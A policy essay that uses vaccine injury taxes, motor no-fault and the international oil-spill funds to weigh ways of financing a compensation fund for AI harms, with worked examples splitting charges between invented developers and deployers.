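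Canadian provinces have adopted stricter and looser versions of no-fault. In *Three Essays on Insurance*, Ghazal (2008) compared four provinces that had adopted no-fault with three that had kept liability, and estimated that fatal accidents rose by about 5 per cent overall. The increase was 6.29 per cent in Quebec and Manitoba, where injured people cannot sue, and 4.11 per cent in Saskatchewan, where they can sue above a monetary threshold. Ontario, which allows lawsuits for injuries that meet a verbal description of severity, had no significant increase. One would expect this pattern if the loss of liability caused the increase, although four provinces are a small sample.

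Based on the later studies, a modest increase in deaths is more likely than not, but the earlier results are mixed and the estimate around the time of adoption is weak. The percentages do not apply to AI, because companies calculate the cost of precautions more deliberately than drivers do and face no physical danger from their own products. Motor no-fault also largely fails the test of marginal saving, because a driver's premium covers the driver's own injuries and someone else's premium covers the victim's. An AI fund whose contributions were based on the harm each company caused would preserve more of the incentive to prevent harm. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Cummins and his co-authors similarly thought that states could keep no-fault motor insurance if they made drivers with bad records pay much higher premiums.

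## Charging a flat amount per unit: vaccine injury funds

The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program is funded by a tax on each dose. The tax is no higher for manufacturers with bad records or for vaccines that injure people more often. Congress created the programme in 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market and those that remained had raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by the health policy organisation KFF.

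Anyone who blames a covered vaccine for an injury must claim from the programme before suing. The claim is against the Secretary of Health and Human Services rather than the manufacturer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination the first symptoms must appear. If an injury matches the table, the programme usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the claimant must prove that it did. Claimants who lose may still be able to sue, within limits, but the programme keeps most disputes away from the manufacturers.

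### How the tax works

The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A flu vaccine is therefore taxed at 75 cents and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine at $2.25, according to *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* by HRSA, the agency that runs the programme. The tax applies to vaccines sold by the manufacturer, producer or importer (OpenJurist, *26 USC 4131*). The Treasury collects the money and invests the balance. A few companies make all the payments, so clinics and patients have nothing to file.

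The companies that send in the tax do not necessarily bear it. Relias Media's *Vaccine Prices Should Drop* (1997) described manufacturers passing it on to purchasers, including state governments. The federal government also buys vaccines, through its Vaccines for Children programme. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Vaccine excise tax flat rate proposed by HHS would reduce industry payments* reported that the health secretary, Donna Shalala, estimated that a lower tax proposed by the Clinton administration in 1995 would save $46.8 million on those purchases in fiscal 1996. Some of the scheme's money therefore comes from taxpayers, through the price of vaccines.

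The trust fund held $4.66 billion on 30 September 2025. In the preceding fiscal year, KFF reports, it received $131 million from the tax, $169 million in interest and $63 million in refunds, and spent $314 million. Interest on past surpluses brought in more than the tax, but a new AI fund would have no such reserve to draw on.

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) puts awards and lawyers' fees alone at $206.6 million for the same year. Lawyers received about 31 per cent of that, partly because the programme usually pays them even when a claim fails. Awards and fees for fiscal 2026 had reached $183.5 million by 1 August.

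### From risk-based rates to a flat rate

The first tax, which took effect in 1988, varied widely between vaccines. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 105-33* (1997) and the notes to the U.S. Code (2010) list the same original rates.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose before the 1997 change | Tax per dose since |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus (DPT) | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) | $4.44 | $2.25 |
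| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus (DT) | $0.06 | $1.50 |

DPT differs from DT only in that it also protects against pertussis, or whooping cough, so the pertussis component accounted for $4.50 of the $4.56. According to Thompson, Orenstein and Hinman's 2020 review, *Performance of the United States Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, Congress based the rates on the expected number of doses and on scientific opinion about each vaccine's relative risk. Merck, a vaccine manufacturer, had told the US Attorney General that the charge should depend on each vaccine's record of adverse events, according to Pink Sheet.

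In August 1997 Congress replaced the schedule with the flat 75 cents. The Senate committee reported that the old rates reflected the estimated probability and severity of injuries, but that medical researchers thought the data too limited to distinguish finely between childhood vaccines. The committee concluded that one rate would be simpler. Its own bill set the rate at 84 cents, while the administration had proposed 51.

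Later payments suggest that the early estimates were poor. GAO's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2000) reports that vaccines against whooping cough and polio accounted for 88 per cent of the fund's payments. The charge had been only 29 cents a dose for polio vaccine but $4.44 for MMR, which accounted for only part of the remaining 12 per cent. The number of doses and the size of awards also affect these percentages, but the percentages are hard to reconcile with charging fifteen times as much for MMR as for polio vaccine.

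The old schedule also failed to reward safer products. Manufacturers developed a newer whooping cough vaccine, DTaP, which uses purified parts of the bacterium and causes fewer reactions than the whole-cell vaccine in DPT. The tax on both was $4.56, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, because the rate applied to any combination that included a whooping cough vaccine. A company that switched to DTaP therefore saved nothing on the tax. Charging by risk encourages safety only if the categories are narrow enough to separate a safer product from the one it replaces.

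Congress also had a separate reason to reduce the tax, which was raising far more than the programme needed. The fund had grown to $1.3 billion, and the government had borrowed $948 million of surplus tax revenue for other purposes by 1998, according to GAO's *Vaccine Injury Compensation*. The surplus justified lower rates but not a flat one, because Congress could have cut every rate in proportion and kept the differences between vaccines. The Senate committee left the question open and asked the Treasury to study whether the evidence could support a tax that reflected each vaccine's medical risks.

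### Schemes in which manufacturers pay nothing

COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up a no-fault scheme in 2021 for 92 low- and middle-income economies. The scheme's funding was also calculated as a levy on each dose, but donors paid it. The levy therefore could not make manufacturers more careful, but it tied the fund's income to the number of people vaccinated, and so roughly to the number who might claim.

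The US programme for pandemic countermeasures has no levy. Congress created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program in 2005 to compensate people injured by vaccines, drugs and other products used in declared emergencies. It also gave manufacturers immunity from most lawsuits so that they would develop such products quickly. Taxpayers fund the programme through annual appropriations. A company that sells both flu and COVID-19 vaccines therefore pays tax on its flu vaccines but not on its COVID-19 vaccines, which stay in the emergency programme until the end of 2029.

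By 1 March 2026 the emergency programme had received 14,733 claims, decided 7,423 and found 135 eligible, KFF reports. It had paid 81 claimants a little over $13 million in total, most of them less than $10,000 each. The tax-funded programme has compensated 48 per cent of the petitions it has decided. The emergency programme requires stronger evidence, has no judges and does not pay claimants' lawyers, so funding is probably not the main reason for the difference. Still, a fund without its own revenue must compete with other spending in the annual budget.

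The case for using public money is also weaker for most AI products than for vaccines. Vaccination protects people other than the patient, and governments ask the public to accept its small risks. Tran questions whether the state should underwrite private technological risk in fields that do not clearly produce such public goods.

### Disputes over coverage in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, promised in 2025 to overhaul the main vaccine injury programme, which he accused of inefficiency and corruption. Disputes since then have been about which injuries it should cover and which vaccines the government should recommend. They show that when the rate is fixed by law, claims can grow without a matching increase in revenue. Congress sets the tax, but the health secretary can add injuries to the table of covered injuries after consulting an advisory commission and the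 public.

Kennedy has argued for covering more conditions, including autism. There is no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism, and the programme rejected that theory after a long inquiry in the 2000s. Big Cities Health Coalition's *Letter to ACCV on VICP* (2025) cites an estimate that adding autism could cost nearly $100 billion at first and about $30 billion a year afterwards. HRSA counts 5.65 billion doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, or about 300 million a year. Raising $30 billion a year from that many doses would take a charge of roughly $100 a dose.

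Changes to vaccine recommendations could also affect revenue. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised the childhood schedule without a formal vote of its advisory committee (Grantmakers In Health, 2026). A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed in April. An executive order of 29 May directed the CDC and the committee to review the evidence and update the schedule as far as the law allowed (Congressional Research Service, *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*, 2026). If new recommendations lead doctors to give fewer doses, tax revenue will fall at once, but people will keep filing claims over earlier doses. The programme takes two to three years on average to decide a claim.

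In October 2026 the health department announced a research clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better monitoring could supply some of the data that Congress lacked in 1997. But paying doctors to report will also lead to more reports of illnesses that followed vaccination by coincidence, so the number of reports would be a poor basis for setting rates.

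### Does a flat tax reward a safer vaccine?

Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 million doses of flu vaccine a year and pays $75 million in tax. At the average rate for flu vaccines, about 300 of the people vaccinated would receive compensation. The fund spent about $200,000 per award in fiscal 2025, including lawyers' fees, so these claims would cost it about $60 million. If the manufacturer halved its injury rate, the fund would save $30 million a year, but the manufacturer would still pay $75 million in tax.

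The flat tax also raises far more per claim from some vaccines than from others. The figures below apply the present tax to HRSA's counts of doses distributed from 2006 to 2024 and compare the results with its counts of compensated petitions.

| Vaccine | Compensated claims per million doses | Tax per dose | Tax raised per compensated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetanus alone | 36 | $0.75 | $21,000 |
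| Influenza | 3.1 | $0.75 | $246,000 |
| MMR | 1.2 | $2.25 | $2.0 million |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib) alone | 0.10 | $0.75 | $7.2 million |
| DTaP, polio and Hib combined | 0.21 | $3.75 | $18.1 million |

These figures are rough measures of danger. HRSA counts each petition under the first vaccine listed in it, and about 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury. Injuries also differ in severity. Even so, the charge per dose is five times as high for the combined vaccine as for the flu vaccine, although the combined vaccine has about a fifteenth as many compensated claims.

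Many of the flu claims involve shoulder injuries, which can happen when someone injects the vaccine into the wrong tissue. The programme added these injuries to its table in 2017. Flu vaccines accounted for about 82 per cent of the 510 shoulder claims it compensated in fiscal 2019, according to Thompson and colleagues. Nurses and pharmacists can prevent these injuries with better technique, but pharmacies and clinics pay nothing into the fund. A manufacturer could also prevent them by developing a vaccine that needs no injection, but its tax would stay the same. Similarly, if an AI fund charged only developers, a deployer that used a sound model carelessly would contribute nothing.

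Defenders of the flat tax can reply that other institutions keep vaccines safe. Regulators license them, manufacturers recall faulty batches, and a company with a dangerous product loses its reputation. The programme's history supports this. DTaP replaced DTP in the United States even though both carried the same tax, and HRSA records no DTP doses distributed between 2006 and 2024. The country also stopped using oral polio vaccine, which in rare cases caused paralysis, and those injuries ended. Public vaccination policy brought about both improvements.

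The fund's records can help improve safety, whether or not its tax does. Its staff noticed the shoulder injuries because claims for them were rising. Thompson and colleagues also report that a federal advisory committee proposed in 1996 to charge an extra 5 cents per vaccine component to pay for safety research, but Congress never adopted the proposal.

### Whether AI has equivalents

A vaccine regulator tests a fixed product for a stated use, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use to test, and its developer may update it every few weeks. Tran argues that even careful assessment beforehand cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system. A health chatbot is closer to a vaccine because a regulator can test it on medical questions. If it diagnoses patients, it may also need approval as a medical device. The EU's AI Act also sets safety requirements for high-risk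 systems, but it lets the providers of many such systems check their own compliance.

Recalls can work better for AI than for vaccines when the developer runs the model, because it can replace a faulty version for every customer at once. The effect of reputation is harder to compare. A patient may not know which developer's model a chatbot uses, just as few patients choose their brand of flu vaccine. Professional buyers have more influence than patients in both markets, but a government that buys vaccines for millions of children has far more data on injuries than a small firm choosing a model.

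The reply is therefore fairly strong for an approved medical product that runs on its developer's servers, but weak for a general-purpose agent that anyone can download. A flat charge would be riskiest for such agents.

### A flat charge on tokens

The token looks like the obvious equivalent of a dose, because developers already count tokens to bill customers. In the invented fund, Developers A and B together serve 1,500 trillion tokens a year, so a charge of 20 cents per million tokens raises $300 million. A pays $120 million and B pays $180 million, compared with $150 million each when developers alone pay a percentage of revenue. Deployers H and C pay nothing directly.

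At a fixed rate of 20 cents, neither developer saves anything by preventing harm. If the fund resets the rate each year to match its costs, A saves 40 cents and B saves 60 cents for each dollar of harm prevented.

Developers would probably pass the charge on in their prices, so deployers would bear it in proportion to how much text they process. Suppose Deployer C's customer service uses 200 trillion tokens and Deployer H's health services use 50 trillion. If developers passed on the full charge, C would pay $40 million and H would pay $10 million, even though H does the high-risk work.

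A dose exposes one person to one small risk, whereas the number of tokens in an answer has little to do with its danger. A false statement that two drugs are safe together might take 20 tokens, and a harmless novel more than 100,000. A token charge also penalises some safety measures. Having a second model check every medical answer before the patient sees it can double the number of tokens, and therefore the charge. The extra cost is small, because A earns about $17 and B about $11 per million tokens, but it still discourages the check.

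As token prices fall, a fixed charge per token takes a larger share of developers' revenue. If prices drop to a tenth of their present level and customers use ten times as many tokens, the developers' revenue stays at $20 billion, but the fund collects $3 billion, or 15 per cent of it. The vaccine tax has the opposite problem. Congress never linked the 75 cents to inflation, as Thompson and colleagues note, so its real value falls every year. An AI fund could avoid both problems by setting its total budget first and recalculating the rate each year. In this example, that would lower the charge to 2 cents per million tokens.

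Even if the rate were reset, a flat charge would still raise the price of cheap models by a larger proportion than that of expensive ones. A charge of 20 cents per million tokens would triple the price of a small model that sells for 10 cents, but add less than 1 per cent to the price of one that sells for $25. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, and one that redesigned its system to use a fifth fewer tokens for the same text would cut its contribution by a fifth without making anyone safer. The law could count characters instead, but it would still need rules for images, sound and the reasoning that a model generates before it answers.

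Much of a per-token charge would fall on agents, because they read files, plan steps and retry failed ones. The charge would be $10 for an agent that uses 50 million tokens to write software overnight, and a fiftieth of a cent for a medical answer of 1,000 tokens. Some agents warrant a higher charge because they can spend money or delete files, but the number of tokens doesn't measure that risk, since an agent can authorise a ruinous payment in a few words.

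### Queries and subscriptions

A charge per query fits a simple chatbot better, since each answer exposes one person to one possible error. If all 1,500 trillion tokens were used for 1,000-token answers, there would be 1.5 trillion queries, and a charge of a fiftieth of a cent per query would raise the $300 million. Falling token prices would not change the charge per query, though they might encourage people to ask more questions. If the law counted only the patient's question as a query, a safety check by a second model would not add to the charge.

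That definition works badly for agents. The man whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship while he slept had given it one assignment, which might count as one query. If the law counted every request the agent's software sent to the model, one assignment could produce hundreds of charges, and developers could reduce that number by combining requests.

Subscriptions are the easiest unit to audit, because companies already keep billing records. With 100 million subscribers, the fund would need $3 a year from each. The amount would stay the same however many tokens a subscription included, so the fund could predict its income. But someone who asks for recipes once a month would pay as much as someone who runs twenty agents all day. People who use free products would pay nothing. Deployer H would also pay nothing if it bought model access by the token, even though its chatbot might advise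 millions of patients.

A fund for a single sector could choose a unit more like a vaccine dose. For health chatbots, that might be a completed consultation, which the deployer can count and which changes little when the underlying model becomes cheaper or uses more tokens. Deployer H would then pay the fund directly. At $1 a consultation, it would owe $40 million for advising 40 million patients once each, and halving its error rate would not reduce that amount.

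## Charging by volume and splitting the bill between two industries: oil-spill funds

The international oil-spill funds also charge a flat amount per unit, here a tonne of oil, but they pay only for losses that the shipowner does not cover. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes the tanker's owner pay first, and the 1992 Fund Convention makes companies that receive oil by sea pay the rest, up to a ceiling. By March 2025, 145 states had joined the first treaty and 122 the second, according to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025). The United States joined neither and has its own Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund.

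The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental organisation in London, run the second layer. They have paid £823 million in compensation since 1978, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### How the two layers work

A tanker owner is strictly liable for pollution from its ship. The owner escapes liability only by proving that the damage resulted from war or a grave natural disaster, or was caused entirely by someone else's sabotage or a public authority's neglect of navigational aids.

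The first treaty also limits what the owner pays. For a ship of up to 5,000 units of gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, the limit is about $6 million. It rises by $838 for each additional unit and stops at $119.3 million for ships of 140,000 units or more. The limit does not apply if the owner caused the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result.

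Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, such as crude or heavy fuel oil, must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. They cannot sue the crew, the ship's manager or the company that chartered the ship. Lawyers call this channelling liability to the owner, and nuclear law does the same with reactor operators. The owner can still try to recover its money from others under national law.

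The 1992 Fund, which the second treaty created, pays when the owner is exempt from liability (except in war), when the owner and its insurer cannot pay, or when the damage exceeds the owner's limit. The owner and the Fund together pay at most $269.7 million per accident. A Supplementary Fund raises that ceiling to $997 million in the 33 states that have joined it.

A tanker of 50,000 units has a limit of $43.7 million. The table shows who would pay for spills of different sizes in a state that belongs to both funds.

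| Damage | Shipowner | 1992 Fund | Supplementary Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $30 million | none | none |
| $150 million | $43.7 million | $106.3 million | none |
| $500 million | $43.7 million | $226 million | $230.3 million |

In a small spill, the owner saves a dollar for each dollar of harm it prevents. But it saves nothing by reducing a $500 million spill to a $150 million one, because it pays $43.7 million either way. Preventing either spill entirely would save it $43.7 million. The owner therefore still has good reason to avoid accidents, but the limit gives it little reason to contain a large spill.

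### The charge per tonne

A company contributes to the 1992 Fund if it received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state during a calendar year. Governments report the names of these companies and the tonnes they received. They must also report smaller receivers that belong to the same group, so a company cannot avoid the charge by splitting its imports among subsidiaries.

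The Fund's assembly of member states first decides how much money it needs, then divides that sum by the total tonnage. In November 2025 it decided to collect £8 million for the General Fund, which pays for administration and for roughly the first £4.1 million that the 1992 Fund spends on each accident. The IOPC Funds put the oil that contributors received in 2024 at 1,445,223,684 tonnes, so the calculation was:

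£8,000,000 ÷ 1,445,223,684 tonnes = £0.0055355 per tonne

A company that received 10 million tonnes owed £55,355. One that received 151,000 tonnes owed £836, and one that received 149,000 tonnes owed nothing.

For a large accident, the assembly sets up a separate Major Claims Fund. Each company's contribution depends on how much oil it received in the calendar year before the accident. After the *Marine Honour* spill of June 2024, the assembly levied £30 million and then another £15 million on oil received in 2023. A company that received 10 million tonnes that year owed £199,454 for the first levy and £104,126 for the second. It could not reduce either bill by receiving less oil after the spill, and a company that first received oil in 2024 owed nothing for either levy.

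Once the 1992 Fund has settled all claims from an accident, it returns any money left, with interest, to the companies in proportion to what each paid. It collected £118 million for the *Erika* spill of 1999 and returned £51.2 million, in 2012 and 2014. For a smaller accident in 1997, the *Osung No. 3*, it collected £3.5 million and returned £3.7 million. An AI company that paid into a fund like this might no longer exist when its refund was paid.

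Basing contributions on the year before the accident works well for oil because imports change slowly, but AI revenue can multiply within a year. If a deployer's revenue grew from $100 million to $1 billion in the year of an accident, the fund would charge it on only a tenth of its revenue for that year.

### Whether the regime rewards safer shipping

A company that received 10 million tonnes in 2024 pays about 0.7 per cent of the General Fund levy, so it saves less than a penny for each pound of harm it prevents. It pays the same rate per tonne whether its oil arrives in a new ship or a badly maintained one. If it chartered the ship, channelling also protects it from victims' claims. The charge therefore gives it almost no reason to choose ships carefully.

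India's *Review of 1992 Civil Liability and Fund Conventions* (2025) argued that the 150,000-tonne threshold makes this worse, because companies that pay nothing may not supervise the ships that bring their oil. India offered no data, and the argument is weak at the current charge. Without the threshold, a company that received exactly 150,000 tonnes would owe about £830, however carefully it chose its ships.

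Insurers can do more to reward safety in the shipowner's layer, because they can set prices by risk. Steamship Mutual's *International Group Reinsurances 2026/2027* (2025) lists what a group of shipowners' insurers will charge members for shared reinsurance. Tankers carrying persistent oil pay $0.5758 per gross ton and those carrying lighter products pay $0.4337, with rates that reflect each category's claims. For a ship of 50,000 gross tons, the difference is about $7,100 a year. Individual insurers also raise premiums for owners with bad records. These prices cover many kinds of claim besides pollution. They are evidence that claims affect what owners pay, but not that owners have fewer accidents as a result.

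Owners without insurance escape even this pressure. Delegates at the Funds' meetings in November 2025 worried about the "shadow fleet", tankers that often carry sanctioned oil and may be unsafe or uninsured. If such a ship has an accident and its owner cannot pay, the oil receivers pay the owner's share as well as their own. Türkiye asked governments to share lists of reliable insurers, according to the IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025). Other delegations replied that such lists would quickly go out of date and might make a dubious insurer look respectable.

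In an earlier paper (IOPC Funds, 2020), India objected to cargo interests paying when the shipowner had not met its own obligation. Without their payment, however, the victims of uninsured ships would get nothing. An AI fund with two layers would face the same choice if the first payer were a small company, so it would need to check that company's insurance before an accident.

### Rebalancing the bill: STOPIA and TOPIA

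When each industry pays for a different layer of the cost, their shares depend on the size of the accidents. Shipowners pay almost the entire cost in a year of small spills, while oil receivers pay most of the cost of a single very large spill. Steamship Mutual describes a review of claims from 1978 to 2003, which found that the split varied widely from year to year but was roughly equal over the whole period.

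The Supplementary Fund threatened that balance when it opened in 2005, because only oil receivers would pay into it. A group of 13 mutual insurers that cover about 90 per cent of the world's tanker tonnage responded with two voluntary agreements among shipowners.

- Under the Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA), owners of small tankers repay the 1992 Fund, so that they bear up to $26.6 million of the damage themselves. If a tanker of 5,000 units causes $20 million of damage, the owner's legal limit is $6 million and the Fund pays the other $14 million. The owner then repays the Fund the $14 million.
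- Under the Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA), owners repay half of whatever the Supplementary Fund pays. No accident had involved that fund by the end of 2025, so owners had repaid nothing.

Victims see no difference, because they deal with the same payers as before and the two industries settle the balance afterwards. An AI fund could likewise pay a patient quickly and leave developers and deployers to adjust their shares later.

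The insurers review the balance every ten years, and the agreements call for a correction if either industry has borne more than 60 per cent of the cost. The 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86 per cent. They received no correction, because claims from the *Hebei Spirit* spill of 2007 were still open and could have changed the result. The 1992 Fund eventually levied £131.5 million for that spill and returned £7.3 million. The insurers planned to present the next review, covering February 2016 to February 2026, at the Funds' regular meetings in October 2026.

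A target share with a trigger for correction would be useful for an AI fund, since nobody knows yet how large AI accidents will usually be. But ten years is too long for an industry that changes so fast, and the rule should specify how to treat large claims that are still open. It could use the best estimate of each claim and correct the shares again when the claim closes.

### Unreported oil and the cap on Japan's share

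The charge depends on governments reporting how much oil their companies receive. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic's went back to 1999. Because the assembly sets the total it needs, each unreported tonne raises the rate for everyone else.

The effect is small when little oil is missing from the reports. The 2025 levy was based on 1.445 billion tonnes, including estimates, while the reports listed by the IOPC Funds add up to 1.425 billion. If the Fund had used only the reported oil, the company with 10 million tonnes would have owed £56,126 instead of £55,355.

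Since November 2023 the Funds' director has been able to send invoices based on estimated oil receipts. He can do so for past years too, according to *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies*, published by CMI, an association of maritime lawyers. Panama and Senegal later completed their missing reports, and the Fund then invoiced companies in both countries.

The Fund also puts pressure on governments. If a state is at least two years behind with its reports, or its companies are two years behind with payments, the Fund assesses the government's own claims after a spill but delays paying them. The Fund still pays private victims, such as fishermen. The policy applied to 16 states at the end of 2025. One delegation objected that the treaties do not authorise the delay, and another warned about its effect on developing countries and small islands.

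Companies that receive an invoice nearly always pay. By November 2025 the 1992 Fund had received 99.58 per cent of the contributions it had ever levied, so the harder task is identifying who owes them. A national AI fund would have better information on revenue, because tax authorities already collect it. It could also copy the 1992 Fund's use of estimated invoices, basing the estimates on a company's purchases of computing power or its tax return.

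Large payers also complain about the present division. India's companies received 17 per cent of the contributing oil in 2024, the largest share of any country, while 38 member states received none. According to India, the ten largest importing countries supplied nearly 73 per cent of contributions in 2023, although every member benefits from the protection. India wanted major oil producers and other consumers to contribute too, but withdrew its proposal on the opening day of the November meetings. The obvious reply is that the countries that receive the most oil by sea also create much of the traffic that can cause a spill.

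Until 2010, the Supplementary Fund softened this concentration by capping the share of a year's contributions that any one country's companies paid at 20 per cent. The fund's first levy raised £1.4 million for 2006. Japan had 31.64 per cent of the oil on which it was charged, so its companies would have paid about £443,000 without the cap. They paid £280,000 instead, and companies elsewhere paid the other £163,000. A company with 10 million tonnes of oil paid £10,889 in Japan and £20,154 anywhere else. The cap ended once members' reported oil passed a billion tonnes.

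A similar cap of 30 per cent in the invented AI fund would cut the contributions of Developers A and B from $100 million to $90 million each. Deployer H's would rise from $40 million to $48 million and Deployer C's from $60 million to $72 million. A cap may persuade a dominant company or country to accept a fund, but smaller payers contribute more for the same amount of business, and the largest payers' incentive is weaker.

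### Revenue as a contribution base

An AI fund could base its charge on revenue instead of tonnes, as the invented fund does with its 1 per cent charge on all four companies. Revenue is easier to audit than tokens, and falling token prices do not distort the charge.

However, the charge counts some money twice. Suppose H pays A $1 billion for the use of its models. The fund charges that $1 billion as part of H's sales and again as part of A's. On H's $4 billion of sales, the fund therefore collects $50 million, $40 million from H and $10 million from A. If a single company trained the model and sold the same health service, it would pay only $40 million. The charge therefore favours developers that sell their own products over independent deployers that compete with them.

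Oil can also be counted twice. If one ship unloads crude at a port and another ship carries it to a second port, both receivers count the same tonnes. This is reasonable for oil, because each voyage creates a new risk of a spill. A deployer may also add risk when it builds a product on a model, but the price it pays the developer doesn't measure that risk.

The fund can remove the double counting in two ways, and the choice affects who pays. Both reduce the base to $27 billion and raise the rate to 1.11 per cent.

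| Party | Charge on all revenue | Deployers deduct what they pay developers | Developers deduct what deployers pay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $100 million | $111 million | $100 million |
| Developer B | $100 million | $111 million | $89 million |
| Deployer H | $40 million | $33 million | $44 million |
| Deployer C | $60 million | $44 million | $67 million |

The deduction for deployers works like value-added tax, charging each company only on what it adds. It suits a fund meant to put more of the cost on developers. The deduction for developers requires them to know which customers contribute. Otherwise, sales to small or foreign deployers would not be charged at all.

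Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose two health chatbots each advise 10 million patients a year. One charges $10 a patient because a nurse reviews its riskier answers, and the other charges $5 and has no nurse. Under a levy of 1 per cent of revenue, the safer service would owe $1 million and the riskier one $500,000. A free chatbot with no direct revenue would owe nothing, and a company that adds AI to a search engine or an office package would have to decide how much of its income to count as AI revenue.

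The oil funds' size threshold would also need care in an AI fund. At half a penny a tonne, exempting small oil receivers avoids paperwork and loses almost no money. But a health start-up with $5 million in revenue would owe $50,000 at 1 per cent, which is probably worth collecting, and it could still injure many people. If the threshold were $100 million in revenue, a company that crossed it would suddenly owe $1 million, so it might delay growth or split itself up. Charging only revenue above the threshold would avoid the jump, and counting commonly owned companies as one, as the oil funds do, would deal with splitting.

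### Separate accounts for separate hazards

The oil treaties were the model for the HNS Convention, which covers other hazardous and noxious substances carried by sea. The convention will take effect on 29 November 2027, and thirteen states had joined by the end of June 2026, according to its official website (HNS Convention, 2026). Shipowners' insurance will pay first and a fund financed by cargo receivers will cover the rest, with a limit of about $360 million per accident, according to PortCalls' *UN maritime treaty on hazardous cargo liability takes effect Nov 2027*.

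The new fund will cover cargoes as different as acids and liquefied gas, so a single charge per tonne would make receivers of a fairly safe cargo pay for accidents with a dangerous one. The convention therefore provides for separate accounts for oil, liquefied natural gas and liquefied petroleum gas, and a general account for other substances. Receivers of each cargo will pay for accidents involving that cargo.

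An AI fund could open one account for high-risk uses and another for everything else. Suppose high-risk uses cause $240 million of the year's $300 million in claims. The four companies together earn $10 billion from high-risk uses, so they pay 2.4 per cent of that revenue into the first account. To cover the remaining $60 million, they pay 0.3 per cent of their other $20 billion of revenue into the second.

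| Party | High-risk account | Ordinary account | Total | Total with a single 1% charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $48 million | $24 million | $72 million | $100 million |
| Developer B | $96 million | $18 million | $114 million | $100 million |
| Deployer H | $96 million | none | $96 million | $40 million |
| Deployer C | none | $18 million | $18 million | $60 million |

C no longer subsidises health services. H now saves 40 cents for each dollar of high-risk harm it prevents, compared with 13 cents under the single charge.

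An account must still have enough contributors to absorb a large accident. The HNS Convention could not take effect until its members had reported at least 40 million tonnes of cargo for the general account, and they reported 49.5 million. A separate account for AI in radiology might have only a handful of contributors, and one bad year could ruin them all. The fund would also have to decide which account each sale belongs to. An inspector can identify a cargo of liquefied gas, but a developer may not know whether a customer is using its general-purpose model to write advertisements or advise patients.

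### Who resembles the shipowner?

The developer is the natural candidate for the shipowner's role when it runs the model on its own computers, because it operates the thing that fails and can repair a fault for every customer at once. It is also more likely than a small deployer to have the money or insurance to pay. The deployer then resembles the oil company, which earns money from what the ship delivers and can choose a safer ship next time.

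But a shipowner usually buys its ship from a shipyard, then hires the crew, plans the voyage and decides when the weather is too bad to sail. A deployer similarly takes a model that somebody else built, decides which questions it may answer and watches for errors. On this view the developer is the shipyard, which pays into neither layer of the oil regime. The comparison fits open-weight models especially well, because they run outside the developer's control.

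Even if the deployer corresponds to the shipowner, developers could still finance the second layer. Oil receivers make good payers partly because they are few and large, as are the companies that train leading models. Developers also profit from every product built on their models, as oil companies profit from shipping.

Small accidents fall entirely within the first layer, so whoever can prevent them most cheaply should pay for that layer. For an error such as a missed drug interaction, that is usually the deployer. A very large loss is more likely to come from a model fault that affects many products at once, and developers can do more about that. For most consumer products, this favours charging deployers first and developers second, provided that deployers are required to carry insurance. The order should be reversed if the main danger is an agent that the developer runs and the deployer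 can barely adjust.

### Two layers applied to one accident

Suppose H's chatbot, which uses A's model, causes $90 million of damage in one accident. If the developer pays first, up to a limit of $30 million, A pays $30 million and the deployers share the other $60 million in proportion to revenue. H pays $24 million and C pays $36 million. C pays the most, although the accident involved neither its product nor its supplier's model.

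If the deployer, H, pays first up to the same limit, it pays $30 million. Developers A and B have equal revenue, so they split the rest and pay $30 million each. The table compares both orders with a single charge on everyone's revenue.

| Party | Revenue charge | Developer first | Deployer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Developer B | $30 million | none | $30 million |
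| Deployer H | $12 million | $24 million | $30 million |
| Deployer C | $18 million | $36 million | none |

A therefore pays $30 million under all three rules, but its incentive to limit the damage differs. Cutting the loss from $90 million to $50 million would save A $13.3 million under the revenue charge and $20 million if the deployer paid first. It would save A nothing if A paid first, because the loss would still exceed A's limit. The same reduction would save H $16 million if the developer paid first and nothing if H did.

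The fund could avoid this gap by making the first payer pay a third of every dollar instead of the first $30 million. The first payer would then always gain from containing an accident, but its bill would have no limit, which would make insurance harder to buy. The fund could also scale the $30 million limit to the size of the business, as a shipowner's limit depends on the size of its ship, because that amount is trivial for A but would ruin a small developer.

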